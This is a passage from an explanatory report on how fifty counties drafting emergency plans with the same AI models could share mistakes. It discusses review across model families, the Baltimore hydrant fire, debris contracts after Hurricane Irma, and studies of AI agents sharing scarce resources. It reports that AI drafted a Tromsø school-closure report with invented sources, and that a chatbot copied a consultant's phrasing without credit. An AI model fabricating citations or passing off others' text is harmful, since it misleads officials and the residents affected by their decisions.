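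The review would still remove many mistakes. In the earlier example, Alder's model got 20 facts wrong, and Birch's model would have given the same wrong answer on six of them. If Birch's model reviews Alder's draft, it gives a different answer on the other 14, and the planner can look them up. Alder's plan then has six mistakes instead of 20, but all six are common to both models, compared with six of 20 before the review. Such a review lowers the number of failures but raises the share with a common cause, much as Knight and Leveson suspected that testing does for software.

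Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how much it helps to choose a reviewer from a different family of models. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

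Across 15 open-weight models, choosing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading the models' internal judgments, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both acceptance rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A planner should therefore not accept a much worse reviewer for the sake of variety. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation supports this, since firms made the best hires with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

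Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation φ, the judges are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. Kohli's panel had a φ of 0.39, so its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but unanimous approval is still not proof that a plan is sound.

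Choosing the models carefully helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the groups that differed most by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability. That gain is useful, but few one-person emergency offices will run five models.

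Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A planner could ask two models whether the high school is above the flood level, and separately whether it is below. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't detect a mistake when both models consistently agree on the wrong answer. It also can't find an omission, because someone has to think of the claim before asking about it.

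### How carefully officials check AI drafts

Human reviewers don't share a model's training, so they are the best chance of catching what models miss, but how often they do is unknown. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) describe pervasive staffing problems and shrinking funds among emergency managers in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*. Jensen and colleagues add that people buying AI tools for this work have little time, technical capacity or standard information about how the tools perform. These findings are reasons to expect weak checking, but they don't measure it.

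In *Generative AI in EM*, the emergency-planning consultant Tim Riecker accepts that AI can save time if people review its output. He mainly worries about people who pass off its text as their own with little input, and he thinks most users are choosing work that is "fast and cheap". Riecker also tested a chatbot on subjects that few others write about. It reproduced some of his phrases word for word, usually without naming him. A planner could mistake one consultant's opinion for established practice, especially if a neighbouring county's draft had the same passage.

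The best-documented failure to check AI-drafted work comes from Tromsø, a city in northern Norway. In early 2025 the municipality proposed closing schools and kindergartens, supported by a 120-page report (Pivot to AI's *Norwegian city used AI to generate report that recommended closing schools* (2025)). Residents found that many of the report's sources didn't exist, and the education news site Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) also reported that AI had fabricated them. Officials admitted using generative AI to help draft the report, and the city suspended the closure plan, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI-Assisted Report by Tromsø Officials Cited Non-Existent Sources in School Closure Proposal*. In April 2026 Tromsø Municipality (2026) published a tender for a new evidence base on its nurseries and schools, so the mistake delayed its planning by at least a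 year.

Tromsø was a single report, so it doesn't show that two cities would get the same invented sources, but it does show that officials can publish a long, consequential document without looking up its references, which is about the easiest check to make. Newer models invent sources less often. In Alemohammad and colleagues' tests, where the models were given real papers, no model invented more than about 1.2% of its references. Checking references alone would still miss an omission or a badly chosen assumption.

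The people who caught the mistakes in Tromsø were about to lose their schools, so they had a strong reason to read closely. In Kingsland, Georgia, the problems with the data centre ordinance came out after the council had passed it, when a large project was at stake. Few residents read a flood plan that closely. FEMA's reviewers have to read mitigation plans, but a model's draft is likely to satisfy their checklist.

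### Correcting a shared mistake

A shared mistake can also be easier to find and correct. Bommasani and colleagues observe that machine learning has benefited from sharing because an improvement to a common component reaches everyone who uses it. If fifty planners make fifty different mistakes, somebody has to find and fix each one separately.

Counties could discover a mistake much sooner if they all share it. Suppose each county has a 2% chance each year of a local flood that would expose a certain mistake in its plan, and that these floods are independent. If only one county has the mistake, it will take 50 years on average to discover it. If all fifty have it, there is a 64% chance each year that at least one of them discovers it, and the average wait is about a year and a half. The rest could then correct their plans before their own floods. Accident investigators improve aircraft in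 the same way, since the findings from one crash apply to every plane of that type.

Before it could warn other counties, the flooded county would have to blame the plan rather than the size of the flood, and then realise that the faulty assumption came from the model. Nobody keeps a list of the counties that used the model, so it could then only publish a general warning and hope that busy planners read it.

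Correcting the model also changes only future drafts. Plans that counties have already adopted stay as they are until somebody revises them, which can take five years for mitigation plans. County officials can't edit the model themselves, and its developer may never hear about the problem. It would probably be quicker for FEMA or a state to publish the corrected assumption, so that planners could paste it into their requests instead of relying on the model's own.

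An early warning also requires a local disaster that reveals the mistake before a widespread one does. Local floods don't reveal mistakes about mutual aid, and some hazards have no local version, such as the pandemic that tested Britain's influenza-centred plans.

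## What plans should have in common and how to separate their errors

Counties can lend each other pumps, boats and crews only if the equipment fits and the crews understand each other's orders, so some parts of their plans should be identical. If a region made every plan as different as possible, it would lose much of the mutual aid that lets it survive a few failures.

### Hoses that did not fit

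On 7 February 1904 a fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies arrived by train from Washington within a few hours, but their hoses would not screw onto Baltimore's hydrants. Only some of the hoses brought by other crews, who came from as far away as New York, fitted. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Seck and Evans (2004), in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, explain that each manufacturer patented its own connections, which protected it from competition. The country had about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling.

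The National Fire Protection Association set a standard fire hose coupling in 1905, but by 1914 only 287 of 8,000 American cities and towns had it. Oakland, California, still used its own coupling size in 1991, when a fire in the hills above the city killed 25 people. Engines from neighbouring departments with the standard couplings could not connect to Oakland's hydrants. The city replaced them all afterwards. In 2004 only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had hydrants that fully met the standard.

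Seck and Evans treat the couplings as one of several causes of the damage, and they don't estimate how much of either city would have survived with standard hydrants. They also describe a cheap partial fix, which is to carry adaptors. Fire districts on the border between Maryland and Washington do this because their hydrants differ. But a crew has to know in advance whose hydrants it may need, and that is harder when help comes from three states away.

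Plans need to fit together in the same way. The National Incident Management System, which FEMA maintains, gives American responders common terms, a standard command structure and standard categories of equipment and teams. FEMA's *Typing Resources* explains that the categories guarantee a minimum capability, so a county that orders a certain type of pump or rescue team knows roughly what will arrive. The categories also help a county see what it lacks.

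A good standard specifies only what organisations need in common to work together. The 1905 standard set the width and thread of hose couplings and left each city to decide where to put its hydrants and which engines to buy. Terms and forms are also fairly safe to share. Responders use them in small emergencies all year, so they should notice a bad one long before a regional flood.

### Which parts should match

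The hydrants suggest a way to sort the contents of a plan:

| | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The same everywhere** | Names of roles, types of equipment, forms for requesting help | Crews from elsewhere must understand them at once |
| **Different in each place** | Evacuation routes, the river level that triggers a warning, where people without cars live | The right answer depends on the place |
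| **Checked together** | Buses, fuel, pumps, ambulances, debris trucks | Several sound plans can count on the same supply |

A shared model should be useful for the first row, since a planner can ask it to put a draft into the standard terms. It is risky for the second row if the planner leaves out local details. For the third row, the model's quality makes little difference, because a planner's request normally describes one county, and a draft based on that request can't show what neighbouring counties have ordered.

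Some items don't fit into one row. The likely length of a power cut depends mostly on the regional grid, so counties can sensibly use the same evidence to estimate it. They could still store different amounts of reserve fuel, as the hospitals that GAO visited after Katrina had done, so that an error in the estimate would not stop every generator on the same day.

### Dividing the counties among several models

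The most obvious remedy for a shared model is to use several. In the example of the fifty counties, mutual aid works if at most ten plans fail. Suppose that any model's draft has a 4% chance of failing, and that when it fails, it fails in every county that uses it. The chance that more than ten plans fail then depends on how the counties use the models, and on whether the models' failures are independent or half of each model's failures come from mistakes that all of them share:

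| | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| **One model for all fifty counties** | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| **Two models, 25 counties each** | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| **Five models, ten counties each** | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| **All counties use the majority answer of five models** | 0.06% | 2.0% |

Using two models instead of one makes the region more likely to be overwhelmed here, because a failure of either is enough. The failure is smaller, though, since 25 counties still have sound plans. Splitting the counties among models reduces the risk only when each model serves no more counties than the remaining counties can rescue. That is hard to arrange if most planners prefer the same two or three products. Someone also has to find out which model each product runs on and persuade some counties to use a model that isn't the best one.

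Models from different vendors share many mistakes, so the right-hand column is more realistic, though the figure of one half is only illustrative. In that column, shared mistakes account for 2 percentage points of the risk no matter how the counties divide up the models.

In both columns, pooling several models into one draft does better than splitting them, and it also lowers the average number of failures. This fits the hiring simulation, where the pooled algorithm did best. But a majority is easy to count only when the question has a few possible answers, such as whether a road will flood. Two drafts of a shelter plan may differ in ways that no vote can settle. The majority can also outvote the one model that is right, as often happened with the questions on Colombian law. The planner would be safer treating each disagreement as a question to look up.

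But fifty counties would then be repeating the same work. A state office could do it once and publish the result. The counties would again share one draft and any mistakes left in it, but the draft would have a known author who could keep a list of the counties using it and send them corrections.

### Asking one model for different plans

An easier option is to keep the same model and ask it for a plan unlike everyone else's. Results were discouraging in the experiment where Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies of a model for differing. The copies still matched 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B, which hardly responded to the incentive. The average over all pairs of models, most of them pairs of different models, was 8%.

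The researchers then tried several ways to make the copies differ. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself lowered the matching rate by only about two percentage points. Giving each copy the age, occupation and other characteristics of a real person helped, as did adding randomness, but models with these personas still did worse than people. The personas brought no improvement on average across all pairs of models.

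Asking a model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better. Copies of the same model gave matching answers 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models without the list. The models could therefore produce many answers but tended to give the same few. Ballestero and colleagues collected the original answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

Different answers are useful only where several are about equally good. A county should not randomly choose the river level that triggers an evacuation, but it could randomly choose which of ten fuel suppliers to call first. Two counties that pick at random will choose the same supplier only 10% of the time. But if all fifty counties pick at random, at least one supplier will probably have eight or more customers while others have two or three. A regional office could instead assign exactly five counties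 to each supplier.

Groups of AI agents completed more jobs on average when each agent received a different instruction. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Some groups got no number in their prompts, some got one number for the whole group, and in others each agent got its own. With the model Sol, groups averaged 6.00 jobs without a number, 5.12 with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. With Gemini, the averages were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25.

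With individual numbers, the agents spread their requests for the resource labelled A better within each group than with common numbers. They requested it about equally often overall in both cases, so they had not simply become more cautious or more daring. A third model, Haiku, chose A in every condition, so the method doesn't work with every model. Still, it takes very little effort to try. A state could give every county a different starting point on the same list of suppliers, which would be better than publishing a single recommended supplier.

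### What asking again cannot fix

Planners can also generate several drafts from one model and compare them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asking whether a developer with one set of data can train several accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake.

How to separate errors depends on where they come from. Some come from bad luck in the random choices made during training, and training again on the same data can then produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for replicable learning methods, which nearly always give the same answer when trained on different samples of data with their random choices held fixed. Let *q* be the chance that one model is wrong about a case, and let ρ be the chance that two samples lead to different answers. For a proportion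 of at least 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that *k* models trained on the same sample are all wrong is at most (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*. If *q* is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least nine samples in ten, the chance that three models are all wrong is at most 0.8%.

Other mistakes come from gaps in the training data. Suppose that 1% of counties have a dialysis clinic on a floodplain, and a developer trains models on 100 plans from randomly chosen counties. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 comes from such a county. If so, every model trained on them may overlook such a clinic, however often the developer repeats the training. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the developer would need about 690 plans. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method needs extra data of this kind. They warn that running several models gives false security unless the models are based on independent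 data.

Their theorems are about programs that learn to answer yes or no, not chatbots that write documents, and the replicable methods need so much data that giving each model its own data usually takes less. But the distinction should also apply to chatbots. A second draft from the same model can correct an unlucky choice of words or numbers, but it probably won't mention a danger that the model never learned to connect with floods. Collecting thousands more plans won't help either if their writers all overlooked that danger.

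### Local records and choices made in advance

A county's easiest source of independent data is its own records, such as call logs from past floods, the list of homes with oxygen machines, and the repair history of the pumps. Giving these records to the model addresses the cause of the shared mistake, because each county supplies information that the other 49 don't have.

The burden falls mostly on counties with poor records. A town that last flooded in 1955 may have only a few newspaper cuttings, so its planner may turn to federal maps that every other county also uses. Records of past disasters can also mislead if the river has changed or the town has grown. A planner who gives the model the flood history but not the list of people without cars will still get the model's assumptions about transport.

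Planners can therefore go further and settle the important choices before they open the chatbot. In the programming contests that Burtch studied, people's work converged less on the decisions they probably made themselves than on the details they left to the model. A planner could write down, in a page or so:

- how many days the power may be off
- what share of residents will need a shelter
- which river level triggers each step
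- how long the county must manage without outside help
- who will need transport, and in what kind of vehicle

The order matters because a planner who first reads "three days" in a well-written draft may never ask where the number came from. Finding better answers may take a day or two of calls to the electricity company, the schools and the bus operator. That is a burden for a one-person office, but the calls are a large part of what makes planning useful.

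If a state distributed such a list of questions, any subject missing from it would probably be missing from many plans. FEMA's checklist has the same weakness. A list of questions is still safer to share than a finished draft, as long as the state doesn't fill in the answers.

### Reviewers who have not seen the draft

Readers of a finished draft easily miss what it leaves out. Before sharing the draft, a planner could ask a few people with very different jobs, such as a home-care nurse, a school bus dispatcher and a nursing home manager, to list what they would need in a flood. Anything on their lists that is not in the plan is a possible blind spot.

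The evidence for this method is indirect. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made some of the same errors, but a nurse is less likely than another emergency planner to share the assumptions in FEMA's courses. In Tromsø, residents rather than officials caught the invented references. The method takes several people a few hours each, and a small office may find it hard to recruit them.

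Neighbouring counties sometimes review each other's plans. If both counties drafted with the same model, the reviewing planner is not an entirely fresh reader, having in effect already read most of the plan and found it reasonable. A county should ask its reviewers which tools they have used, and should not let them summarise the plan with the model that wrote it.

### Exercises

An exercise tests whether people can carry out a plan. In the cheapest kind, officials talk through a scenario. In a more demanding kind, they do what the plan requires. Discussion alone could have missed the problem with electric wheelchairs at the Florida nursing home, but loading one onto the contracted bus would have revealed it in minutes. Moving frail residents for practice is expensive and can hurt them, so planners have to choose which steps to try for real.

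An exercise reveals mistakes only if its scenario goes beyond the plan's assumptions. An exercise based on influenza would not have exposed the main gap in Britain's pandemic strategy. If the model that drafted a flood plan also writes the exercise, the scenario could easily repeat the plan's assumptions, such as power returning after three days. It would be better to base the scenario on a real disaster elsewhere and keep its actual timings.

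A county that runs an exercise alone also can't discover that its neighbours are counting on the same buses, because the dispatcher will truthfully say that the buses are available. Counties could instead all phone their suppliers at the same hour, ask how many vehicles each would send that day, and add up the answers. This would take a morning and could reveal more about mutual aid than separate full-scale exercises in every county.

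### Counting the trucks

Florida had no such count when Hurricane Irma struck in September 2017. Many municipalities had signed contracts in advance with debris-removal companies to secure trucks at a low price. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Pre-Disaster Debris Removal Contracts in Florida* (2020), at least 50 municipalities had trouble with these contracts. In 22 of them the main contractor did not honour the agreement, and 43 reported poor performance, such as delays or missing equipment.

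Having several contractors did not guarantee trucks. One municipality had contracts with five companies, and none could find the equipment or drivers it needed. Another had six contractors, but the main one didn't answer calls, the second left five days after the storm, and the other four could not find any equipment. The companies relied on subcontractors to do the work, and these were scarce because Hurricane Harvey had hit Texas a few weeks earlier. The Miami Herald reported that AshBritt, one of the largest contractors, had signed dozens of contracts. According to AshBritt's lobbyist, its haulers were leaving to work for governments that paid more than the agreed rates.

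The five or six contracts looked like independent backups but could fail together because they relied on the same subcontractors, much as two planning products from different vendors may run on the same model. Comparing only the contractors' names across the region would have missed part of this problem. Somebody had to ask each company which subcontractors it would use and how many other places it had promised them to.

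During the shortage, thirteen municipalities switched contractors and paid higher prices, with increases of up to 110%. One of them paid an extra $563,586 although its new rate was only $1.25 more per cubic yard. Contractors eventually honoured the original price for 24 municipalities, but many did most of the work only after finishing better-paid jobs elsewhere.

A comparison would also have revealed common omissions. The inspectors read 43 contracts and found that 28 set no deadline for finishing the work, and 12 lacked the terms that federal rules require for ending a contract. A reviewer who saw only one contract might have taken a missing deadline for one town's oversight.

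Nobody with a view of the whole state was looking for these patterns. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that FEMA had no way to track problems that many municipalities shared. FEMA disputed the claim that, nearly seven weeks after the disaster declaration, it had not yet identified the contractors' performance as an issue. It also said local governments were responsible for overseeing debris work. The inspectors had to write to 865 local officials to find out what had happened, and 102 municipalities answered. The number of municipalities with problems may therefore have been well above 50, although those with complaints were perhaps more likely to reply.

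The low response suggests that a state should not rely on voluntary surveys. It could require each county to submit a one-page list of its suppliers, subcontractors and promised quantities with its plan. An official might need a few days to compare fifty such pages. A language model could help by extracting supplier names from older plans, since the official can check each match with a telephone call. Getting companies to reveal their other customers is harder. A count for one state would also not have shown that Texas was about to need the same trucks.

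### One agent for everyone

Once a region knows that its counties are counting on the same trucks, someone has to decide who gets them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether AI agents divide a scarce resource better when each person has a separate agent or when one agent serves everybody. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, groups arranging meals and trips, and programmers trying to get fixes into a release before a deadline.

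The single agent did better than the separate agents in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The difference was smaller in the programming setting, where the single agent scored 92% and the separate agents 81%. In the group bookings, the single agent fulfilled a particular person's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

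Larger groups did worse partly because nobody took charge. As the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the person's request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when ordering.

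A regional planner should centralise only the parts of the plans that draw on one supply, and leave routes, triggers and local needs to the counties. A single agent writing every county's plan would have the great advantage of seeing every county's demand for buses, but if it left out people without cars, it would leave them out in all fifty counties. Paliskara and colleagues measured how well agents shared a resource in each scenario, but did not test what happens when a single agent's mistaken assumption affects every plan, so their study doesn't support using one agent to write them all.

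The researchers' remedies also suggest that counties could keep their own agents. Adding a lead agent, which directed the others and had no jobs of its own, improved results in groups of every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. A region with fifty counties may need more than a single lead.

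In the clinic, agents shared a calendar and patient notes, and for four of the five models they did as well or better when they could not message each other. A shared record of who has booked what may therefore be more useful to counties than more meetings. Clear rules also helped. When the researchers told every Opus 5 agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the group bookings, a rule that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with about 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule. A similar rule for hospitals would be to check the regional list before signing a contract with a bus company.

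The researchers in these experiments could give a lead control of the budget, but a regional planner usually can't order a county to give up its trucks, and counties may exaggerate their needs. The counties would therefore have to agree on an order of priority before the storm and write it into their contracts. After Irma, price decided the order instead. Most municipalities had little to enforce, because 32 of the 43 contracts that inspectors read did not commit the contractor to any particular pace of work.
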